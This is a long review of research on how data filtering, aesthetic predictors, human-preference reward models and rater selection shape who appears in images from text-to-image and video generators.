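Developers have good reasons to filter, and they must remove some images regardless of the effect on representation. LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

Filtering also makes generators safer. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on datasets with different proportions of sexual, violent, hateful and other unsafe images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to provoke unsafe images. With no known unsafe images in the training data, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the data was unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% was. Harmless prompts produced about 1% unsafe images whatever the data contained, so the filtering mainly protected against people trying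 to get such images.

The team found no measurable loss of quality, but it measured only realism, match with the prompt and predicted human preference. None of these measures tracks who appears in the images, so a model could score just as well even if it generated far fewer women.

Stricter filtering modestly reduced unsafe output, from 16.6% to 13.6%. The team kept only pictures that four classifiers all considered safe, which removed another 14.7% of the collection. Aubin and colleagues used a similar rule, removing any picture that at least one of three classifiers flagged.

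Such rules also combine the classifiers' false alarms. Suppose that three independent classifiers each wrongly flag 2% of pictures of women and 1% of pictures of men. Together they would wrongly remove 5.9% of the pictures of women and 3.0% of the pictures of men. A video filter that rejects a clip if it flags any frame would have the same problem, because each frame is another chance for a false alarm.

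Friedrich and colleagues achieved a larger gain without removing more pictures, by replacing the text encoder with one that other researchers had trained to suppress unsafe meanings. Unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

A generator can combine things it learned separately, so it can still produce child abuse images after known ones are removed from its training data. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any collection that includes adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using a harmless stand-in for the abusive content. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions. The filtering gave limited protection when users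 could only send prompts, and none when they could retrain the model.

Filtering out images of children also changed how the generators depicted other subjects. They had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and they were less likely to show young women when prompted for a "woman" or "mother". The filter may have mistaken some young adults for children. Developers could instead keep images of children and remove sexual content, but OpenAI's filters for such content removed images of women at a higher rate than images of men.

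Friedrich and colleagues have released their models to researchers. Anyone with access could give the models neutral prompts such as "a ceo" and count the women in the images to see whether the stricter filter changed who appears.

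## Whose taste decides which training images count as good?

Developers also filter training data by how good the pictures look. They usually use an aesthetic predictor, a model trained on ratings from a limited group of people, to score billions of pictures those people never saw. The best-documented predictor comes from LAION, the non-profit that collected Stable Diffusion's training data, and it gives its highest scores mainly to realistic landscapes, city views and portraits. Researchers know roughly whose ratings it learned from, but nobody has tested whether those people's tastes caused this pattern.

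### How the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor works

LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, describes the predictor in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022). CLIP first turns a picture into an embedding $z$. The predictor multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot z + b$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the scores come close to people's ratings of a set of sample images. Because the predictor works only from CLIP's embedding, it can inherit CLIP's biases. The score also depends directly on subject matter. If the embeddings of sunsets and car parks differ in a direction with large weights, a sunset gains points regardless of how well it was photographed.

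Schuhmann's team also tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. They chose the simple one because, in their "subjective view", it gave the most appealing results when they ranked LAION-5B's pictures. They then scored the 2.37 billion pictures with English captions and released subsets with different minimum scores.

| Lowest score kept | Pictures | Share of the English-caption pictures |
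|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

According to the *Stable Diffusion* model card on Hugging Face, version 1.1 was trained on LAION pictures without an aesthetic cut-off, and later versions continued training on pictures that scored above 5. Buschek and Thorp report in *Models All The Way Down* that Midjourney also fine-tuned its model on pictures that scored 5 or higher. The set of pictures that scored 6.5 or higher is far smaller, and researchers use it to fine-tune generators, test training methods and build new collections. Some also use the scoring model to grade finished images.

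A strict cut-off magnifies the effect of small differences in score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which roughly fits the table, and one kind of picture scores 0.1 points higher on average. With a cut-off of 4.5, those pictures pass 1.13 times as often as the others. The ratio rises to 1.25 with a cut-off of 5 and to 1.8 with a cut-off of 6.5. A bias measured at 6.5 may therefore be much weaker in the data that trained Stable Diffusion.

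### Which captions reach the top set

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, starts with the 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5. It uses pointwise mutual information, the measure of association described earlier, to find which identity words were more or less common than expected in the captions of pictures scoring 6.5 or higher.

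Of the search terms, "woman" or "women" had the strongest positive association with a high score. Captions were more likely to reach the top set if they mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and less likely if they mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. Asian and African terms did better than white, European and Latino ones, but captions often leave out that a person is white.

"Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, about 2.5% of the top set. "Gay" appeared in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none. Some of these words were probably rare before the filtering too. Even so, a developer who fine-tuned a generator on this set alone would give it almost no examples of the other five terms.

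These figures describe captions, which can be a poor guide to who is in the pictures, as the DataComp study's counts of caption words and faces showed. The source of the pictures could also explain part of the association. The 25 most common websites supplied 36% of the pictures scoring 4.5 or higher and 52% of the top set. Sites where artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, were more prominent in the top set. If people on those sites often use titles like "Woman in a red coat", the word "woman" would be common in the top set even if the predictor ignored the sex of the person pictured.

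A larger share of pictures of women isn't necessarily good for women. Taylor and colleagues connect the result to the male gaze, the idea in art criticism that western pictures have long displayed women for male viewers' pleasure. A generator trained on more such pictures could show women more often but also objectify them more. They also warn that more images of women in training data could help people make sexual images of women without their consent.

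The audit didn't test either possibility, because it didn't measure how the pictures showed women. Researchers could test them by comparing how often women appear in sexualised poses above and below the cut-off. Another of the audit's results gives a little evidence against a general preference for nudity. Among paintings on the website WikiArt, only 3 of 1,923 nudes (0.2%) scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 4.9% of portraits. But LAION's pictures include many photographs, and the predictor may treat those differently.

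### Museum pieces and paintings

The team also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 3,284 scored 6 or higher, and 97% of those came from the first five departments in this table.

| Department | Images | Scored 6 or higher | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 21.1% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 548 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 4.1% |
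| The American Wing | 12,292 | 474 | 3.9% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 435 | 0.7% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 | 0.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 | 0.03% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 | 0.02% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0% |

The five departments hold 45% of the images, so their size doesn't explain their lead. Only 177 images scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. No image from the African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian collections scored that high.

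Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, meaning that the predictor judges art by white, western tastes. They acknowledge that it also favours flat, figurative pictures over objects, and the table suggests that this preference has a large effect. European sculpture and decorative art had a lower rate than Islamic art, and Greek and Roman art had an even lower one, although both are central to the western tradition. A photograph of a vase in a display case apparently scores badly wherever the vase comes from. To separate the effects of culture and medium, researchers would have to compare similar works from different cultures, such as Persian and Flemish paintings of similar scenes.

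The team scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, mostly by western artists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the works but 73% of those scoring 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Neither did any of the 479 works by Salvador Dalí, and one of the 762 by Pablo Picasso did.

Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes, had 376 high-scoring paintings out of 384. If WikiArt classes all 376 as cityscapes, they make up 70% of the high-scoring cityscapes, so the result for that genre depends heavily on these two painters. The preference for realism is better supported, since it appears across several styles and in both art collections. Western artists dominate WikiArt, so the preference can't simply be for western art.

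### Who supplied the ratings

LAION described the predictor as estimating people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Taylor and colleagues used announcements, data repositories and an unlisted video by Schuhmann to work out that the ratings came from three groups, one of which had answered a different question.

| Source | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters | What they judged |
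|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 210 | Users of dpchallenge.com, an English-language photo contest site | Photographs, relative to others on a contest theme |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts | AI-generated images, one at a time |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts | Logo images from LAION-5B, one at a time |

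Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active reviewers on dpchallenge.com, the source of AVA's ratings. Together these reviewers had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. The most active reviewers may differ from the rest, and the site's list may cover a different period from AVA's ratings. According to SAC's documentation, its raters were largely western, educated and technically minded. Fifty people gave 87.4% of SAC's ratings.

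A predictor can give misleading scores if it is trained on contest votes as though they were general ratings. A photograph that scores 6 in a contest about fear isn't necessarily less appealing than one that scores 7 in a contest about skylines. In AVA, contests with negative themes tended to receive lower scores, so a predictor trained on them could learn to mark down frightening or sad pictures. Voters also disagreed most about unconventional photographs. AVA preserves that disagreement, but LAION discarded it by averaging the votes for each picture.

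Schuhmann made some of the remaining choices by eye, such as including each source once in the training data because that looked best to him. In the video he encouraged others to try new models and larger sets of ratings, so he doesn't seem to have regarded his version as final.

### Do the raters explain the results?

The evidence that the raters are to blame for the predictor's bias is circumstantial. About 60% of the rated images were photographs from a contest site with mostly western users, and the predictor gives high scores to realistic pictures and to western art. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the site's photographs and users may explain those scores, but they had no predictor trained on other people's ratings for comparison.

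The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, shows how easily this kind of reasoning can go wrong. It reports that LAION's predictor gives disproportionately high scores to AI-generated images and anime, and attributes this to training data from AI-art communities. Taylor and colleagues attribute the opposite bias, towards realism, to the photographs in the training data. Both biases could exist, because the two teams scored different pictures, but the list of sources would have seemed to explain either result. AI-generated images also made up only about a third of the training data.

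CLIP is another possible cause. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, found that the predictor scores unaltered photographs of real faces higher than copies with lightened or darkened skin. This adds some support for the link with realism but doesn't show where the preference came from.

An experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the predictor is tiny and the ratings are public. Researchers could retrain the predictor without the contest photographs, or without the AI-generated images, and score the museum's collection again. That would show the combined effect of each source's pictures and raters on the scores. To isolate the raters' tastes, researchers would need people from other countries and backgrounds to rate the same pictures.

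### Baidu's replacement

Baidu also tested two newer predictors, ArtiMuse and UniPercept. Both favoured black-and-white photographs and some casual snapshots. The company illustrates these biases with a few chosen images, which don't show how common the errors are.

It then built its own predictor. Annotators compared pictures in pairs and chose the more aesthetically pleasing one, because people who give scores from 1 to 10 tend to shift their standards as they work. A Swiss-system tournament, which pairs pictures with similar records in each round, reduced the number of comparisons. Annotators first had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement, and each completed a separate tournament so that no ranking mixed different people's standards. The pictures included posters, anime, product shots and everyday snapshots as well as professional photographs.

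On a benchmark of 1,000 images, the rankings from Baidu's new predictor correlated at 0.74 with human judgements, compared with 0.45 for UniPercept and 0.29 for LAION's predictor. But Baidu labelled the benchmark with the same tournament method and entry test as in its annotation work, which gave its own model an advantage. The benchmark's annotators had backgrounds in art, design or photography, and many came from Chinese art schools and universities. Their taste may suit Baidu's product better, but they are still a selected group.

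Baidu's examples of errors include ArtiMuse giving high scores to amateur photographs of group dancing in public parks. In China, many people who dance in parks are older women. If the photographs show them, a predictor that scores such pictures lower would also remove pictures of older women from the training data. Baidu compared types of image, not the people in them, so its results can't show whether this happened.

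The scores also affect how often the generator trains on each subject. Baidu sorted its pictures into 10,000 categories, gave more weight to categories with better average scores, and favoured the best-scoring pictures within each. The categories keep rare subjects from disappearing among common ones, but a subject that people mostly photograph with cheap phones would still get less weight.

### One score or several

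Developers use a single score because they have too many pictures to judge by hand. Buschek and Thorp calculate that looking at each picture in LAION-5B for one second would take one person 781 years of full-time work. A program can sort the whole collection by score, and engineers can change how many pictures they keep by moving one cut-off. The score also filters out many pictures that few people would want to train on. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that, among 39 million LAION images, low scores went to drab pictures full of text and high scores to clear, professional-looking ones.

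Moderate filtering can also improve a generator. In *LACON*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on different portions of 110 million images, selected by quality measures that included an aesthetic score. Keeping about 65% of the images worked better than keeping all of them, but keeping only the top 5% gave the worst results. *Alchemist* (2025) reports that very strict quality thresholds skewed the content of a fine-tuning set and made the output match prompts less closely.

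Critics disagree about the remedy. Caldas Vianna (2023), in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, proposes adding raters from the Global South, raters from marginalised cultures and people who don't use image generators. The score would then reflect a wider range of tastes, but averaging the ratings would still hide disagreement among raters. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a model aligned with average taste serves an imaginary person and may override a user who wants an ugly or disturbing picture.

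Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is or which visual tradition it belongs to, instead of a better universal score. Developers would then have to state what they prefer, and artists could choose a model that suits their work. AVA is a modest existing example, since its creators labelled 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. The team concedes that companies have little incentive to adopt such measures, because each wants to claim that its model is the best overall.

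Liang and colleagues tested a compromise that uses scores without discarding images. They gave the generator five labels for each of the 110 million images: its aesthetic score, the probability of a watermark, and its sharpness, brightness and visual complexity. Users can then ask for high or low values. With the same amount of computing, this model beat those trained on filtered data in tests of image quality and how well images matched the prompt.

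With this method, a dim phone picture of an executive in Accra stays in the training data. But if the developer sets the aesthetic label to "high" by default, the generator will imitate the pictures that the predictor scored highly, and the old bias could return for anyone who doesn't change the setting. Liang and colleagues didn't measure how the setting affects who appears in the output, although their method would make this easy because only the label would have to change.

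## How do people's preferences between generated images steer the model?

Developers can have people choose between generated pictures, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores to rank pictures or tune the generator. This affects who appears in the output as well as how good it looks. In experiments, some reward models shifted pictures of Black people towards pictures of white people. In one video generator, the share of men shown started at 90% and ended between 61% and 96%, depending on the reward model.

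### From choices to a score

A reward model takes a prompt $p$ and a picture $x$ and returns a score $s(p,x)$. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two pictures' scores into the probability that a person chooses the first:

$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2) = \frac{e^{s(p,x_1)}}{e^{s(p,x_1)}+e^{s(p,x_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(p,x_1)-s(p,x_2))}}$$

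When two pictures have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a picture's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine pictures per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, which gave up to 36 comparisons for nine pictures. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) let people declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each picture.

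A small majority among raters can become a much larger one in the output. Suppose 100 raters compare two equally good pictures for "a ceo", and 60 choose the picture of a man while 40 choose the picture of a woman. The reward model fits these choices by scoring the picture of the man higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Software that keeps the higher-scoring picture from each such pair will then keep the man every time.

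The simplest way to use the score is to generate many pictures from one prompt and keep the one that scores highest, as ImageReward did with 64 pictures at a time. Because this takes a lot of computation, ImageReward also tuned the generator itself. Its method stops the denoising at a random point in the last quarter of the steps, predicts the finished picture, scores it, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. Ordinary training on captioned pictures continues alongside to limit overfitting to the score. Another method, ReNO, keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the picture's score.

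### Who made the choices

Three reward models appear in most of the research on bias: ImageReward, PickScore (trained on the Pick-a-Pic data) and HPS (Human Preference Score). *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares what the raters had to judge for each one.

| Reward model | Who chose | Comparisons | What they had to judge |
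|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators from a professional annotation company | 136,892 | Match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| PickScore | 4,375 users of a web app | 583,747 | Which image they "personally prefer" |
| HPSv2.0 | 57 contractors, including 7 quality checkers | 798,090 | Personal aesthetic appeal, match with the prompt and image quality |

Nearly all of ImageReward's annotators (95.8%) had at least a college-level education. The team tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. Taste still affected the ratings, because the definition of fidelity included being aesthetically pleasing. The definition of harmlessness covered biased content, and the form had a box for pictures that violated protected groups, but the annotators never ticked it. Like an output filter, an annotator who judges a few pictures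 at a time can't detect a skew across many.

Kirstain and colleagues recruited PickScore's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The users wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted to see. Outsiders found their choices hard to predict. The researchers' friends and colleagues scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Preference Score v2* that researchers can't easily check anonymous users' choices for bias.

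Wu and colleagues describe the contractors whose rankings trained HPSv2.0 as 32 women and 25 men, 50 of them no older than about 35. The published breakdown omits nationality and ethnicity. Each ranking in the training data came from one person, and in most cases nobody else checked it, so the reward model learned from individual tastes.

Raters often disagree. On average, two ImageReward annotators agreed on about 65% of image pairs. In tests for HPSv2.0, agreement rose above 90% when one generator was much better than the other, but fell to around 65% for some generators of similar quality. When two pictures are about equally good, the looks of the person in them may influence the choice more.

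### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether attractiveness affects judgements of image quality. They asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

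The team compared the two real photographs in each set, because a generator's mistakes couldn't explain how participants ranked them. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they judged aesthetics (p = 0.028). Chance is an unlikely explanation for these results, but p-values don't measure how large the effects are. Participants rated the faces' attractiveness after ranking them, so some may have made their ratings fit their rankings.

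The team then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, which convert a gap in rating into a chance of winning. Attractive generated faces finished 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones, enough to win about two matches in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in that test. The team set up these matches specifically for the simulation, so the results show that a leaderboard could be distorted, not that an existing one is.

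Researchers tested reward models by editing 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as "young" and "attractive", at varying strengths. They then scored the 16,000 resulting images with the caption "a photo of a face". The "attractive" edits correlated with the score at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for the newer HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another preference model. No other attribute correlated more strongly with the score in these four models.

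For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes mattered more. The correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a separate caption for each face. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this may be because ImageReward's instructions emphasize personal taste the least. That is plausible, but ImageReward also uses a different network from PickScore and HPSv2.1, and its annotators rated each picture on several qualities before ranking. Only the experiment with 47 people compared instructions while keeping the task and the kinds of pictures the same.

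Attractiveness and HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 on two collections of unedited photographs, so attractiveness accounted for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

Reward models can also override a request. For "a photo of an unattractive face", pictures from the generator PixArt-α averaged 0.15 on an attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1, the average rose to 0.87. In a smaller run of 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face white before and after, so this run couldn't reveal a racial shift.

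### Race and sexualised images

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models change a person's race when the prompt doesn't mention it. They needed pictures of, for example, a Black woman that a generator had made from a prompt for "a doctor". Generators rarely produce some combinations, so the team searched for starting noise that would produce them, covering 15 jobs and eight combinations of race and gender. They then ran ReNO for 100 steps on three fast generators. Software labelled the people by comparing CLIP embeddings with those of reference portraits, as in the DataComp study.

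After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, the software classified over 80% of the images of Black people as white. Across all non-white groups, the share that became white was 89.2% with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Nearly all the images that started out white stayed white.

The generators' own defaults could explain part of this. The team had chosen unusual starting noise to produce people the generators rarely produce, so almost any change to the noise might bring back a white doctor. But when the team changed the noise to lower the score instead of raising it, most of the images were still classified as non-white, and with HPS and ImageReward more of them were classified as Black. This is good evidence that the reward models influenced the direction of the change.

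The percentages are less useful for comparing reward models. Each model had a different weight in the optimisation, so the gap between 89.2% and 36.2% partly reflects those weights. CLIP also supplied the embeddings for the racial labels, so any bias in CLIP could affect the counts.

ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness but produced one of the two largest racial shifts. It also turned more than 39% of the women into men, whereas in the study of attractive faces, HPSv2.1 mostly turned men into women. Instructions that reduce one bias may therefore do little to reduce another.

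Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored matched sets of generated images that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave images of white people the highest average scores and images of Asian people the lowest. This held even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest", so an association between white people and praise can't explain the ranking. For prompts about jobs, the gaps between scores for images of men and women tended to follow American labour statistics.

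When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised images for PickScore, using prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", the share that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Kirstain and colleagues had banned app users who made such images, but acknowledged that some remained in PickScore's training data. Those images may have caused the increase, but Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't retrain PickScore without them to check.

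### From human choices to video

Developers also tune video generators with reward models that were trained on still images and score individual frames. Cai and colleagues traced gender bias from the human choices to the finished clips. They started with pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same activity. People preferred the man more often for 18 of 26 activities in HPSv2.0's training data, and the woman more often for 11 of 18 in PickScore's.

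If a coin toss decided which gender was favoured in each activity, men would be favoured in at least 18 of 26 activities about 4% of the time, and women in at least 11 of 18 about 24% of the time. The evidence that PickScore's users preferred pictures of women is therefore weak.

The team next measured each reward model's preference between generated pictures of men and women, then used each model to tune the same video generator. The table shows each model's average score for men minus its average for women, in standard deviations, and men's share of the clips after tuning.

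| Reward model | Score gap | Men's share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

The score gaps predict the direction of the change in the clips, but not its size. HPSv2.0 could raise men's share by only a few points because it was already 90%. HPSv2.1 and PickScore started as versions of CLIP, which had a gap of −0.07, so training on human choices barely changed their averages. Yet tuning with them cut men's share by 29 and 22 points, respectively. The two models' link with attractiveness may partly explain this, because tuning with either one also produced more female faces in the study of attractive faces. Neither team tested this explanation for video.

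HPSv2.1 can't be traced back to its raters' choices because its developers haven't released the data. The evidence linking raters' choices to generated clips is most complete for HPSv2.0, and results from InstructVideo, a released model tuned with HPSv2.0, are consistent with it. InstructVideo shows 76% men, compared with 74% for the model it came from.

The skew towards men existed before the tuning and doesn't seem to come from the video data. In WebVid-10M, a dataset used to train the original video models, women were slightly more common than men for the same activities. Cai and colleagues think the skew came from the image generators those models were built on.

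Tuning had a smaller effect on race. White people made up about 89% of the clips before and, by the published scores, between 87% and 93% afterwards. When the prompt said only "a person", HPSv2.0 scored pictures of white people slightly below those of the average group. Abdel Magid and colleagues, using different pictures and prompts, found that HPS ranked white people highest, so its ranking of racial groups may depend heavily on the test.

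Tuning also made people's appearance more consistent between frames. After tuning with HPSv2.0, the share of clips in which the person's apparent gender never changed rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. This is a technical improvement, but Cai and colleagues warn that smoother clips can make a stereotype look more natural and make it harder to recognise as a failure.

### The objection from pixel fidelity

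Mingyang Xu argues in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* that some apparent prejudice is a penalty for editing. Xu took photographs of 210 real faces and made the skin lighter or darker in small steps, leaving everything else unchanged. Both PickScore and LAION's aesthetic predictor scored the original photographs near the top and gave lower scores to edits in either direction. A researcher who compared only an original photograph of a light-skinned person with a darkened copy could mistake the lower score for a bias against dark skin.

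Changing the lightness of the background instead of the skin lowered these two models' scores by a similar amount. This supports Xu's interpretation, since editing the background doesn't change a person's apparent race. The models score each image without access to the original, so traces of the edit presumably lowered the scores.

Xu also found that a model's scores for generated faces can misrepresent how it scores real ones. On 54 generated images, LAION's predictor appeared to strongly favour darker skin. On the real faces, it favoured lighter skin, but far less strongly. Xu attributes the difference to other features that change when a generator renders skin of different shades.

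The objection applies in part to the faces that Mannering and colleagues edited. They edited each attribute in both directions, so an equal penalty for every edit would lower the scores at both ends, not make them rise with attractiveness. But if the edits that made faces less attractive also left more visible flaws, the correlation would be too high. The team acknowledges that its edits may have changed other aspects of the images. The objection doesn't affect the human rankings or the correlation of 0.35, which come from unedited photographs.

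Xu's finding about generated faces also weakens the evidence from the matched images that Abdel Magid and colleagues and Cai and colleagues scored. Other differences between the images, such as lighting, may affect the scores, so the gaps may not carry over to real photographs. This matters if a developer uses the reward model to filter photographs, but less if the reward model steers a generator, because it then scores generated pictures. If a generator lights white faces better, a preference for good lighting will still change who appears.

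The objection doesn't explain why optimisation turned Black people white. ReNO generates a new picture at each step instead of retouching a finished one, and a penalty for edits gives no reason for the changes to favour one race. ImageReward and HPSv2, the two reward models with the largest racial shifts, also showed the least sign of such a penalty. Xu tested four kinds of edit on the real faces, changing the skin, background, hue or sharpness. LAION's predictor clearly penalised all four and PickScore three, but ImageReward penalised only one and HPSv2 none.

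Skin lightness alone is also unlikely to explain the shift. When Xu used HPSv2 to pick the best of four versions of a generated face, the chosen faces had darker skin on average. Race also involves hair and facial features, and Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute findings about racial categories.

The changes in men's share of the video clips don't depend on edited pictures either. The strongest evidence is an experiment in which Cai and colleagues trained two reward models on the same pictures with opposite labels. Any penalty for flaws in those pictures would have affected both models, so it can't explain why one increased men's share and the other reduced it.

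### Remedies

Changing the instructions takes little effort, and asking participants to judge fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced the bias towards attractive faces but didn't remove it. Participants who took longer over the survey also showed less of this bias, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

None of the four studies trained reward models on the choices of different groups of people, so they can't show how much recruiting other raters would help. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a stricter procedure for selecting raters and choices. Annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the team kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the result. HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness was still substantial at 0.52, though lower than HPSv2.1's 0.68. Keeping only the clearest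 results can't remove a bias that most raters share, and it may discard pairs on which a minority consistently disagrees.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users, instead of modelling a single average taste, and tests each model on 50 of that user's other choices. These users had the most recorded choices, so the test leaves out occasional users. A personal model could suit someone with unusual taste, but it could also learn that person's prejudices.

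In Cai and colleagues' experiment with opposite labels, the reward model that always favoured women produced a much more even mix of men and women. The team used one-sided labels because it expected a neutral reward model to leave the generator's existing skew in place. But the correction was uneven. Men still made up 70% of the clips when the prompt asked for a Black person, compared with 55% for an East Asian person. The shift towards women was also marked for baking and sweeping, so a better average could hide stereotyped roles. Cai and colleagues suggest looking for a mixture of labels that gives a better balance, but they didn't test one.

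Developers can also correct the scores afterwards. If $S$ is the original score and $A$ is a picture's estimated attractiveness, Mannering and colleagues calculate

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

The researchers choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ so that the new score depends as little as possible on attractiveness while staying close to the original. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the corrected scores but didn't tune a generator with them. The method also needs software to estimate attractiveness, which was itself trained on another group's ratings. Using the same method for race would require software to guess the race of everyone in a picture, and classifiers guess race less reliably than gender.

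## Do raters from different backgrounds judge the same image differently?

Raters from different backgrounds do, on average, judge the same image differently, but raters of the same age, gender and ethnicity also disagree a great deal. These disagreements matter because developers train content filters on raters' safety labels and use similar labels to score a model's test images. In borderline cases, the labels also determine in practice what counts as a violation.

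A few raters can have a lot of influence. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used labels from two people to help choose a safety classifier, both with at least a master's degree in computer science or a related field. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), the twelve raters who scored stereotypes were unpaid students from the researchers' own group. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three people who hadn't been screened for disability compared the mood of paired images.

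### How a majority vote hides a minority view

Suppose a fifth of the raters belong to a group in which 70% see harm in an image, while only 20% of the other raters do. The share of all raters who object is

$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.30$$

When most members of one group of raters object to an image but most raters overall do not, a majority vote labels it safe. A filter trained on such labels will learn to pass similar images.

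Hiring more raters from the same pool makes an "unsafe" majority less likely. Five raters drawn at random from the pool have a 16% chance of producing one, and a hundred have almost no chance. Five raters drawn only from the group would have an 84% chance.

### What DIVE found

The precedent for studying disagreement among raters was a collection of chatbot conversations, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In one part of the collection, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations, whereas most projects use three to five raters per conversation.

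In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, groups raters by gender (two groups), age (three) and ethnicity (five). This gives 30 categories, such as Black women aged 18 to 27, with roughly equal numbers of raters in each. The 637 raters, who were in the United States and Britain, gave 31,980 responses to 1,000 images and their prompts. Raters scored each image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), first according to their own view and then according to how they thought other people would see it.

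| Raters | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

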